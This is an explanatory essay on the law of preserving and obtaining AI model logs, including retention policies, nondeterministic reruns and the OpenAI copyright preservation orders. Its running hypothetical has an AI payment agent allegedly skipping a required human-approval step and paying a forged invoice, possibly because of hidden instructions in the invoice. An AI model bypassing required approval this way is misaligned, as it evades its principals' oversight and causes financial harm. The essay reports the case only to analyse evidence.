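# Compelling AI Developers to Preserve and Disclose Model Logs

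## What model logs record and who controls them

A model log is any record that a computer makes while an AI system runs. Logs cover the user's inputs, the model's answers, the steps an AI agent took, the settings and the model version. Companies keep them to run the service, fix faults and catch misuse. In a dispute, logs become evidence. They are often the only detailed account of what happened, and the company that runs the model usually holds them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists logs among seven things that AI companies tend to have and their opponents in court tend to lack. The others are the model itself, its data, internal documentation, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

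In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The wholesaler reaches that model through the developer's API, the interface that lets the wholesaler's software send requests to the developer's. The agent sends $200,000 to an account listed on a forged invoice. The wholesaler says the agent ignored an instruction to ask a person before making any large payment. The developer says the agent did ask, and somebody at the wholesaler approved the payment.

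### The kinds of record

The output log holds prompts and answers. Here it would include any approval request the agent sent. It would not prove that the money moved, since a model's output can describe an action the model never took.

That requires the agent trace, the step-by-step record of the run. It lists each tool call, which is a request the model made to another program such as the bank's payment service, and the response. A complete trace would settle most of the dispute over approval, but often nobody has one. Under OpenAI's data policy for its API, when a model uses an outside company's tool server, that company's retention rules govern the data sent there. If the agent works inside a temporary container (a sealed-off workspace on OpenAI's machines), the files disappear when the container expires. The wholesaler might have to assemble the trace from records on its own disks and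 those held by the developer, the bank and whoever wrote the software in between.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but customers rarely see this text. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back on the next turn. Customers can get a readable summary written by a different model, but on recent models it is off by default. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text from API customers. A blog post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, reports that the session files Anthropic's coding agent saved on the author's own machine contained a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. Anthropic holds the key, so the wholesaler could have the reasoning behind the payment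 without being able to read it, while the developer could presumably still decrypt it. Even readable reasoning has limits as evidence, because the model wrote it before acting and it is not guaranteed to give the real cause of the action.

System prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message) and settings show who told the model what. In the invented case, the wholesaler would have written the rule about large payments into a system prompt, and the case would look quite different if that rule was missing or badly worded. The model version identifies which system acted, which a product name alone may not do because a developer can change the model behind it.

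Safety filters also leave records. These automatic classifiers score conversations for signs of misuse. A score shows that a classifier flagged something at a certain time, but not that the flag was correct or that any person noticed it. Staff access records come closer to showing that someone noticed. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company records every instance of human access to the customer data it must hold on its most capable models, in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. An entry in that log shows that somebody opened a conversation, but not what they concluded.

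### How long the records last

The periods in the table come from the developers' own pages: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its API policy; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Ordinary period | What can last longer |
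|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account |
| OpenAI: temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | Chats that the user decides to save |
| OpenAI: API monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Data that OpenAI needs to prevent harm |
| Anthropic: consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; de-identified training data, 5 years if the user allows it |
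| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years |
| Google: Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes it | Chats that human reviewers read, 3 years |
| Google: temporary Gemini chats | 72 hours | Chats attached to a user's feedback, 3 years |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | |

Thirty days is a short time to keep logs. The wholesaler would notice a missing $200,000 within the month, but a person who followed bad medical advice might not speak to a lawyer until the following year. The companies generally reserve the right to keep data longer where the law requires it, and a demand to preserve evidence relies on that exception. Some statutes also set minimum retention periods.

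The surviving logs are also a skewed sample. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and ordinary API traffic for a month, so after six months the remaining API records are mostly those its classifiers flagged. Nobody can calculate from these alone how often a model misbehaves, because the uneventful runs needed to work out a rate are gone. After two years Anthropic may delete the flagged text too, leaving a classifier score without the conversation it rates.

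Records can become hard to use well before anyone deletes them. According to the publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI first keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The publishers say the compressed logs can't be searched, but this is one side's account. Unlike deleted logs, compressed logs still exist, and recovering them takes engineering time and money.

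Business customers often have different terms. On ChatGPT's enterprise plan, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats, and OpenAI lets them export workspace logs to legal discovery software. Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days and warns that nobody can recover data once its retention period ends. Under such an arrangement, the customer may be the one that lost the evidence. It can also be unclear who legally controls the logs. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI has taken the position that enterprise ChatGPT logs are outside its possession, custody or control.

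According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company never logs inputs or outputs for customers with a zero data retention agreement, so there are no such logs for a court to order anyone to hand over. Some OpenAI features, including hosted agents, may still store these customers' data, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models.

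Zero retention is becoming less common for the most capable models, so short-lived logs of what they did now exist more often, at least for business use. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. The company's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. Google Cloud, which rents out other companies' models alongside Google's own, logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days for certain models, including Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, though a model's provider can approve exemptions.

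A third company, the cloud provider, may hold the log, however. Anthropic says that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. Google Cloud says customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. A person looking for the log may need to ask both the cloud provider and Anthropic.

### Why rerunning the model is a poor substitute

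Giving the model the same task again and watching what it does is a poorer substitute for a lost log than one would expect with a computer program.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally picking each token with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend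 on how busy the server was. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the text.

tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports the size of the effect in the company's test. A thousand identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, gave 80 different completions, which began to diverge around the 103rd token. Developers can remove this cause by making the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, at some cost in speed.

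Other measurements vary with the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old models. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. Ordinary use is closer to 0.7 than to zero. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested at 1.0 because that is most providers' default. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for tracing agents' failures, notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting, in which case a tester cannot turn the randomness down.

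Two runs could phrase the request for approval differently and both send it. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in models that reason before answering, rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to different chains of thought and, in turn, different accuracy. Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If the agent skips the approval step in one run out of a hundred, a tester who runs the task a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it happen (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, if the runs are independent).

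A repeated request may also not reach the same model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent updates by the provider as one reason identical requests give different results, and recommends requesting a dated version where the provider offers one. That helps only while the version remains available. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer may update or retire the responsible model before anyone can examine it. A newer model cannot simply continue from where the old one stopped. OpenAI's API, for example, drops stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family.

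The agent's surroundings have also changed. The wholesaler's agent read a mailbox as it stood that night and received particular replies from the bank. Researchers can avoid this problem by building simulated tools that always give the same reply, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* did, but a real mailbox keeps changing. *Causal Agent Replay* records every input that could vary, then measures how often the replayed run takes the same action. A faithful rerun therefore needs those recorded inputs, which make up much of the log it was supposed to replace.

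Rerunning the agent under the same instructions can disprove a developer's claim that the model never skips approval, if the agent skips it again. But even ten reruns in a row in which it asks properly are weak evidence of what it did on the night in question.

### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what somebody is trying to prove. "The agent paid a forged invoice without asking" is a claim about a single event, so proving it requires the trace of that run, with the system prompt, settings and model version, and preferably the bank's records as an independent check. The wholesaler may already hold much of this evidence.

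If the developer replies that the model almost never skips an approval step, the wholesaler's log cannot test that claim, because it is about how often something happens. Testing it requires logs from many customers, or a sample not chosen to favor one side, together with a count of all the runs from which the sample came. Repeated runs of the same version under controlled conditions can provide part of the answer if that version is still available. Cen and colleagues argue more generally that one kind of access can substitute for another, and a fair number of test queries with enough computing power may work where the developer will not disclose its logs.

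It is harder to establish why the agent paid. The forged invoice may have contained hidden instructions, the approval rule may have been ambiguous, or the model may have learned in training to finish tasks regardless of the consequences. Any of these could leave the same line in the payment record. The inputs and reasoning text help narrow down the cause, but experiments help more. An investigator can restore the run to the moment before the payment, change one thing, and see whether the payment still happens. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this method and needs the exact state of the run at that step.

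What the company knew depends mostly on what its people knew. Filter scores and staff access records are relevant, especially if they date from before the incident. So are test results, customer complaints and internal messages, which are not model logs. A developer could hand over a perfect trace of the wholesaler's run without revealing whether its engineers had seen the same failure a month earlier.

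### How a lawsuit or an audit gets at the records

A civil lawsuit in the United States starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what happened and what law the defendant allegedly broke. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. If the case continues, the main way to get the logs is discovery, the stage in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. The side that asks is the requesting party, and the side that holds the evidence is the producing party. Lawyers can demand documents and data, send written questions, and take depositions, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial. England has a comparable stage called disclosure, but courts in continental Europe generally order parties to hand over much less evidence.

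In federal court, the evidence requested must be relevant to the case, and the request must be proportional, meaning that the burden of producing the evidence is reasonable given what the case needs. If the producing party refuses, the requesting party can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production. The judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it, and can require de-identification, the removal of names and other details that could identify a log's user. According to Cen and colleagues, the relevance test is difficult for a requesting party that has never seen the records, because it must say what they are likely to show in order to justify access.

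Discovery is slow. In the publishers' suit against OpenAI, the New York Times sent its first requests in February 2024, and the fact-finding stage ended about two years later. Logs that expire in 30 days would be gone long before anyone argued over them, so the law imposes a duty to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit has begun or a party can reasonably expect one. A company usually meets this duty with a litigation hold, an internal instruction that suspends routine deletion. Losing, destroying or altering evidence in breach of the duty is called spoliation. Possible penalties include an adverse inference, a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

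After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important facts are in dispute. Few cases reach a jury. Many of the AI cases that Cen and colleagues studied ended before trial, and when court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws, a settlement often followed. A settlement may be good for the plaintiff, but the public may never see the logs.

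If the wholesaler had bought its agent from a software firm and sued that firm, the developer running the underlying model would not be a party to the case. The wholesaler could still send the developer a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, but courts protect outsiders from such demands more strongly than they protect defendants.

In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines the system or its records outside a lawsuit, because a law or contract requires it or the company agrees to it. An auditor does not need an injured plaintiff and can look at thousands of runs instead of one, which is useful for testing claims about how often a model misbehaves. The terms of access determine what the auditor can see, and if no law sets those terms, the company being audited usually does.

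## The duty to preserve logs once a dispute is expected

The duty to preserve helps the wholesaler only if it begins before the developer's record of the payment run expires after 30 days. The duty can begin before any judge is involved.

### When the duty begins

The usual test comes from *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 decision of the federal appeals court covering New York. A party must keep evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or once it should have known that the evidence may be relevant to a future one. A complaint is the clearest notice, and a lawyer's letter threatening to sue is normally enough. The second half of the test is harder to apply because it depends on what people inside the company expected. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employee had sued a bank for sex discrimination. A New York federal judge ruled that the bank's duty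 to keep emails about her began in April 2001, when the people around her already expected her to sue, rather than in August, when she filed a formal charge with a federal agency.

On the night the agent pays the forged invoice, the developer has no duty to preserve the logs, because it has processed one request among millions and has no reason to expect a lawsuit. The wholesaler therefore needs to write to the developer within the month, giving the account, the date and if possible the identifiers of the requests. The duty comes from expecting a dispute, not from the letter itself, but the letter makes it hard for the developer to claim later that it didn't know. Without a letter, whether the duty existed would depend on what the developer's staff had seen. An employee who read a flagged conversation about a serious injury might well have had reason to expect a claim, but a classifier score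 that nobody opened probably wouldn't have given anyone a reason to.

The wholesaler has the same duty once it seriously considers suing, so it must keep its own copy of the trace and the system prompt. If it sues only the firm that sold it the agent, the developer generally has no duty to keep anything until it receives a subpoena.

### What a company must keep, and what it must switch off

A company has to keep only what is relevant to the dispute. The judge in *Zubulake* said that a rule requiring a large company to keep every email and backup tape would cripple it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which deals with lost electronic evidence, the company must take "reasonable steps" to preserve evidence, but perfection is not required. Whether a step is reasonable depends partly on proportionality.

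Within those limits, the company must still put a litigation hold in place under *Zubulake*. For emails, that largely means telling employees to stop deleting them, but preserving model logs means changing software, because a scheduled job does most of the deleting. Somebody has to work out which systems hold relevant logs, exempt those logs from the job or copy them elsewhere before it runs, and check that the exemption worked.

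Preservation is easy in the wholesaler's case because the developer can freeze one account. It is harder in the publishers' case against OpenAI, because the publishers allege that ChatGPT gives users copies of their articles but don't know which users. OpenAI used short text queries to search the most recent 30 days of chats for accounts connected with the examples in the complaints, and kept what it found. To preserve more, a company in its position could try to identify relevant chats by their content, keep a random sample, or stop deleting chats altogether.

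A sample of the data can be enough to satisfy the duty. In *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), a California federal court declined to punish TikTok for keeping its two-week deletion period in place during a lawsuit. TikTok had offered sampled data, and changing the period would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy and security concerns. OpenAI relied on that case, but the New York court reached the opposite result, at least for a time.

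### The OpenAI preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, so the duty had begun by then at the latest. According to the News Plaintiffs, the newspaper's lawyers wrote to OpenAI on January 23, 2024, to remind it that it had to preserve documents about users' requests and the models' outputs, including outputs that repeated training material. OpenAI replied on February 29 that keeping all ChatGPT inputs and outputs indefinitely would be disproportionate and not feasible, and it continued deleting chats under its ordinary policies. OpenAI says the newspaper did not object until December 2024, although the publishers' later court papers cite a Times email to OpenAI from March 5, 2024.

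On January 13, 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its output logs. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, heard the dispute on January 22 and refused to order "wholesale preservation". She also asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the deleted chats, and for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers cited users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". The two sides left to negotiate.

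They made no progress in three months. On April 30, Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the combined copyright cases, ordered every party to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, but added in a footnote that this did not settle any dispute over output logs. A week later the News Plaintiffs (2025) submitted an analysis in which a consultant, Lillian Dai, compared the number of chats OpenAI kept with the number it deleted after the lawsuit began. The figures are blacked out in the public copy, but they evidently impressed Wang, who noted that the January hearing had focused on the billions of chats OpenAI kept, while the new letter suggested that the deleted ones were also numerous.

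On May 13, before OpenAI had answered the letter, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. She refused on May 16 but left the company free to ask again.

At a hearing on May 27, the judge narrowed the preservation order by excluding ChatGPT Enterprise. According to OpenAI's later objection, she also limited the order to what the company had preserved so far, which was text prompts and answers from consumer ChatGPT and the API. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported her assurances that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

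OpenAI then took its objection to Stein, who could overturn the order only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Stein heard argument on June 26 and rejected the objection the same day.

The order lasted about four and a half months. In October the two sides reached an agreement, which Wang approved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the obligation to keep new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, most of them small news sites. The ordinary duty to preserve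 continued.

In an update that month, OpenAI said it still held user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The data starts in April, a month before the order, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day retention period when the order came. Whether OpenAI fully complied is in dispute, and the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026.

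### OpenAI's objections and the court's answers

OpenAI argued most forcefully that the deleted chats were irrelevant. It held tens of billions of chats that users had not deleted, far more than any expert could read, and both sides expected to work from a sample. Losing the deleted chats would matter only if users were more likely to delete some kinds of chats than others. Otherwise, a random sample of the remaining chats would give about the same answer.

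Wang had raised that possibility in January, when she imagined a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit, and asked OpenAI to delete everything. In its brief of May 23, OpenAI (2025) called this pure speculation. It wrote that the publishers had not identified one such user and that, by their own estimate, only 0.006% of the chats might be relevant. It also cited a 2010 New York decision, *In re Application of Chevron*, under which judges should not ordinarily order preservation without a substantial basis for thinking it would serve a useful purpose.

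Wang (2025), in her *Order* of May 16, left open whether infringing users delete more of their chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein went a little further, ruling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright. Neither judge found that infringing users do delete more. The judges were deciding who should bear the risk while nobody knew, and there is a decent reason to put it on OpenAI, since the company can delete a preserved chat later but can't recover a deleted one. Still, a guess about user behavior is a weak reason to keep the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people for long, so it mattered that Wang asked for a way to test it.

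The *Proposed Order Re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), which OpenAI drafted for the judge to sign, called for two random samples of five million rows each from American users' chats between April 14 and May 14. One sample would come from all the chats, and the other only from those that users had neither deleted nor marked as temporary. OpenAI would then count how often each sample contained the publishers' names, their web domains or the word "paywall". If the publishers did not claim to find a material difference between the samples, the preservation order would end.

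The design could have missed a real difference, because the first sample mixes deleted chats with ordinary ones. Suppose that 0.006% of ordinary chats are relevant, that a tenth of all chats are deleted or temporary, and that deleted or temporary chats are twice as likely to be relevant as ordinary ones. The sample of ordinary chats would then contain about 300 relevant rows and the mixed sample about 330, a gap that chance could easily produce. Comparing deleted chats directly with kept ones would show a much clearer difference, about 600 relevant rows against 300. Searching for newspapers' names would produce more hits, but many would come from people who only mentioned a newspaper.

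OpenAI eventually ran a court-ordered search of this kind on its recent chats. The results are redacted in the public copy of the publishers' sanctions motion, so outsiders still can't tell whether Wang's suspicion was right.

The selective-deletion theory does not fit the API. As OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its June 3 objection to Stein, API customers cannot choose individual logs to delete from the company's standard 30-day store. Wang kept the API logs under the order anyway, and her written orders don't explain why. A fairly good reason would be that OpenAI deletes API logs wholesale after 30 days, so it has no large pool of older logs to sample, and the argument that it has already kept plenty fails.

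OpenAI's main public objection was that users own their chats and that it had promised to delete them on request. It compared the order to barring everyone with a Gmail account from deleting emails in case somebody had copied a news article. Wang distinguished keeping the logs from disclosing them. OpenAI would store them separately, and she said she had no interest in ordering it to give the publishers the data it had begun keeping under the order. This reduces the harm to users but still breaks the promise, because a person who deletes a chat about an illness wants it gone, not locked away in a legal department. Users also had little say. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) describes how Jason Bramble, president of a company called Spark Innovations, tried to join the case solely to oppose the order. Wang turned him down on procedural grounds.

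OpenAI submitted a sworn estimate that preserving all conversations across all its products would take months of engineering and cost an amount redacted from the public version. Wang did not decide whether that burden was proportionate. Limiting the order to the systems where OpenAI had already stopped deletion weakened the objection considerably, though OpenAI still said the burden was too great.

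Wang's answer on privacy law was less satisfactory. OpenAI had referred to laws around the world, but its briefs in May and June did not name one that forbade keeping the logs. When the company reported that it was taking steps to comply, Wang took this as the answer to her question about why it "can't". The report showed that keeping the logs was technically possible, but not that it was lawful everywhere.

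OpenAI also argued that the publishers had known about its deletion policies since February 2024 and waited ten months to object. Wang's orders do not address this either. A future requesting party would be unwise to wait as long, because an order like this one saves only the logs that still exist when the judge signs it, which here was more than 16 months after the Times's complaint.

OpenAI takes a stricter view of the duty when its opponents delete messages. In a case concerning Elon Musk's company xAI, which included a dispute over self-deleting messages, OpenAI (2026) argued that the plaintiffs had a duty to preserve relevant communications and had breached it.

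### European erasure rights and an American order

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances. The company may refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a New York court order does not qualify by itself. The company may also refuse to the extent that the data is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

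That second exception is the more promising one for a company under an American order, but it applies only where keeping the data is "necessary". It easily covers the chats of one account at the center of a lawsuit. It is much harder to justify keeping every chat that Europeans delete when only a tiny fraction might be relevant to an American copyright case. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is also enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, although the company can rely on the regulation's other grounds for a transfer. British law has a similar right to erasure.

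The Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, so a company can end up breaking one country's law by obeying another's. Judges are supposed to weigh how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and each country's interests.

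No judge in the OpenAI case has said whether the order and the GDPR were incompatible. When OpenAI addressed whether the order violated the GDPR on its question-and-answer page, it said that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order. The October agreement later released the European, Swiss and British logs from preservation. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe this as a carve-out for privacy compliance in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, and advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product.

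As an exception to the carve-out, OpenAI must keep the logs of accounts linked to the publishers' list of websites, wherever the user is. This narrower hold is easier to defend under European law because someone has given a reason for keeping the logs of those particular accounts.

### Logs that nobody made

The duty to preserve applies to existing records and does not normally require a company to create new ones. The May 2025 order therefore did not cover customers with zero data retention agreements, as OpenAI assured them at the time. The Times also had a form of this protection. OpenAI says its June 2023 agreement with the newspaper prevented it from logging or keeping certain Times conversations.

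The duty to preserve logs gives developers a reason to keep fewer of them. A developer that logs nothing avoids most of the expense of litigation holds, the fights over production and the risk of penalties if something goes missing. Customers may also prefer a developer that keeps no logs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the preservation order against OpenAI put the company at a massive competitive disadvantage, because API customers could move to providers whose deletion promises a court had not overridden. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reported that organizations were scrambling to adopt zero retention. Both are impressions, and neither includes a count of customers who switched.

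One reply to the worry is that the line between keeping a record and creating one is less firm than it looks. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of a file-sharing site who had left their server's logging switched off. A California magistrate judge held that the data already existed because it passed through the server's working memory, and ordered the operators to start saving it. Prompts sent under a zero retention agreement also pass through the memory of the developer's servers, so a judge following *Bunnell* could order the developer to save them from then on, though not to reconstruct earlier ones. The judge in *Bunnell* found the burden of saving the data acceptable, but it is less certain that a judge would do so for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

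Logs also help the companies that keep them. The News Plaintiffs say that shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copied articles attached to the newspaper's complaint. In the wholesaler's dispute, a developer with no logs could not prove that its agent asked for approval. This helps the wholesaler less than it might seem, because a plaintiff normally has the burden of proof and tends to lose when neither side has a record.

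Developers also need logs for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Mythos-class models, a security measure, overrides zero retention for the systems where a record may matter most. A company that stops logging after it expects a claim also risks breaching the duty to preserve. But a developer can still decide early, for ordinary business reasons, to keep very few logs, and only a law that requires logging would prevent that.

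Keeping less can also be the right thing to do. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company minimizes data for its users' sake or to have less to disclose, since it can cite the same policy either way. What the company keeps for itself may be a better sign of its motive, for example whether it deletes agents' traces but keeps usage data that helps it sell more.

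### Model versions, weights and settings

A company can preserve a complete log and still delete the model that produced it. How far the duty extends to the model is unsettled. The argument for including it is that courts have said the duty to preserve is as wide as the scope of discovery, and a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds) are files under the developer's control. If the wholesaler wants to test the claim that the agent almost never skips an approval step, it needs the version of the model that ran that night.

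A developer could reply that the log of the actual run is better evidence than any rerun, which is right for a claim about a single event but much less persuasive for a claim about how often something happens. It could also say that the weights are among its most valuable secrets, but secrecy is a better argument against handing them over than against keeping them. If it objects that old weights are of little use without the software that served them, it could keep that software too. Storing a copy of a retired model costs far less than keeping it running for customers, so a request for storage alone should have a better chance of passing the proportionality test.

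The OpenAI orders offer little guidance on preserving model versions. Wang's order covered output logs, and OpenAI applied it to text prompts and answers. Stein's order of April 30 covered "all evidence that may be relevant", which might well include a model version, but it left the parties to work out what that meant. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is voluntary and gives nobody outside the company a right to use the weights.

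Settings are easier to preserve. System prompts, temperature values and safety-filter thresholds take up almost no space, so a developer would struggle to argue that keeping them was a burden. They also change often, sometimes without notice to customers. The wholesaler's letter should therefore ask for them by name, along with the dated model version, its weights and the software needed to run it. If the developer then deleted that version, it could not claim it hadn't been told the version mattered, even if a court had yet to decide whether the developer had to keep it.

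## Court-ordered production of logs

To obtain a developer's preserved logs in federal court, a party starts with a written request. A judge steps in only if the two sides can't agree.

### From request to order

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party to a lawsuit ask another party to produce documents and data, or to let it inspect, copy, test or sample them. The request must describe what it seeks with reasonable precision. The wholesaler could ask for every log of its own account from the night of the payment, along with the settings and the model version. The developer would have 30 days to answer. If it objected, it would have to give specific reasons and state whether it was withholding anything. It would also have to supply the data in the form it ordinarily keeps them in, or in another form the wholesaler could reasonably use.

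Rule 26 limits requests to logs that are relevant to any party's claim or defense, so a developer's choice of defense can widen what the other side may request. For example, if the developer tells the court that its model almost never skips an approval step, other customers' logs become relevant because they could disprove that statement.

The proportionality requirement is harder for the wholesaler to meet. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Access favors the wholesaler, since only the developer has the other customers' logs, but a judge is unlikely to order months of engineering work in a dispute over $200,000. Rule 26 also lets a company withhold electronic data that it can reach only with undue burden or cost, which might include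 compressed logs. The company has to prove the burden or cost, and the judge can still order production for good cause.

Before filing a motion to compel under Rule 37(a), the wholesaler's lawyers must try to resolve the matter with the developer's lawyers. The losing side normally pays the other side's expenses for the motion, unless the loser's position was substantially justified. The developer risks penalties if it disobeys a judge's order to produce the logs.

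A developer worried about secrecy can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which typically lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. Judges are more willing to compel production when a protective order is in place. The order also keeps the logs from researchers, journalists and everyone else outside the case.

### When the developer is not a party

If the wholesaler sues only the software firm that sold it the agent, Rule 45 governs its subpoena to the developer. The developer can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to produce anything unless a judge orders it to. The wholesaler must seek that order from the federal court in the district where the subpoena requires production, so a lawsuit in Ohio could lead to a second proceeding in San Francisco. The judge must protect the developer from significant expense, which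 may mean that the wholesaler pays for the search. The judge may also refuse to enforce a subpoena that would require the developer to reveal trade secrets.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may also be an obstacle. It bars email providers and similar services from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena, though it is unclear how far the Act covers prompts sent to an AI model. This may not matter much for the wholesaler's own account, since the Act permits disclosure with the consent of the sender or recipient.

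The wholesaler might do better to demand the logs from the software firm. Rule 34 covers records in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and many courts include records that the party has a legal right to obtain from someone else. If the firm's contract with the developer entitles it to its API logs, the wholesaler can ask the firm to obtain them. Either a request to the firm or a subpoena to the developer could work for the records of one account. A subpoena to a nonparty for millions of other customers' logs would be unlikely to succeed.

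### How 1.4 billion chats became 20 million

The first production of chat logs came about 19 months after the publishers first requested them, even though the developer is the defendant in the case, the stakes are very high, and the publishers have the money to keep filing motions.

In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search its compressed logs, so the two sides would have to agree on a sample, according to the objection it filed with Judge Stein on December 10 (OpenAI, 2025). A year after their request, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers filed a motion in July 2025 for 120 million, then accepted 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more.

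How large the sample needed to be depended on a rate that nobody knew. OpenAI had cited Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The publishers and their expert thought that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats contained relevant material. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, they would need about 6.4 million chats if the true rate was 0.006% and about 38 million if it was 0.001%. A sample of 20 million would therefore be large enough at the higher rate but not at the lower one, while the 120 million they first sought would have been enough at either. At the lower rate, 20 million chats would contain about 200 relevant ones, spread over two years and several publishers. That is a small number for studying how one version of the model treated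 one newspaper.

In August the publishers picked nearly 20 million chats from a list of metadata, meaning dates and similar details without the text. OpenAI began to retrieve, decompress and de-identify them. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample covered December 2022 through November 2024. It came from consumer chats that OpenAI had retained, so it left out business accounts and chats that users had already deleted.

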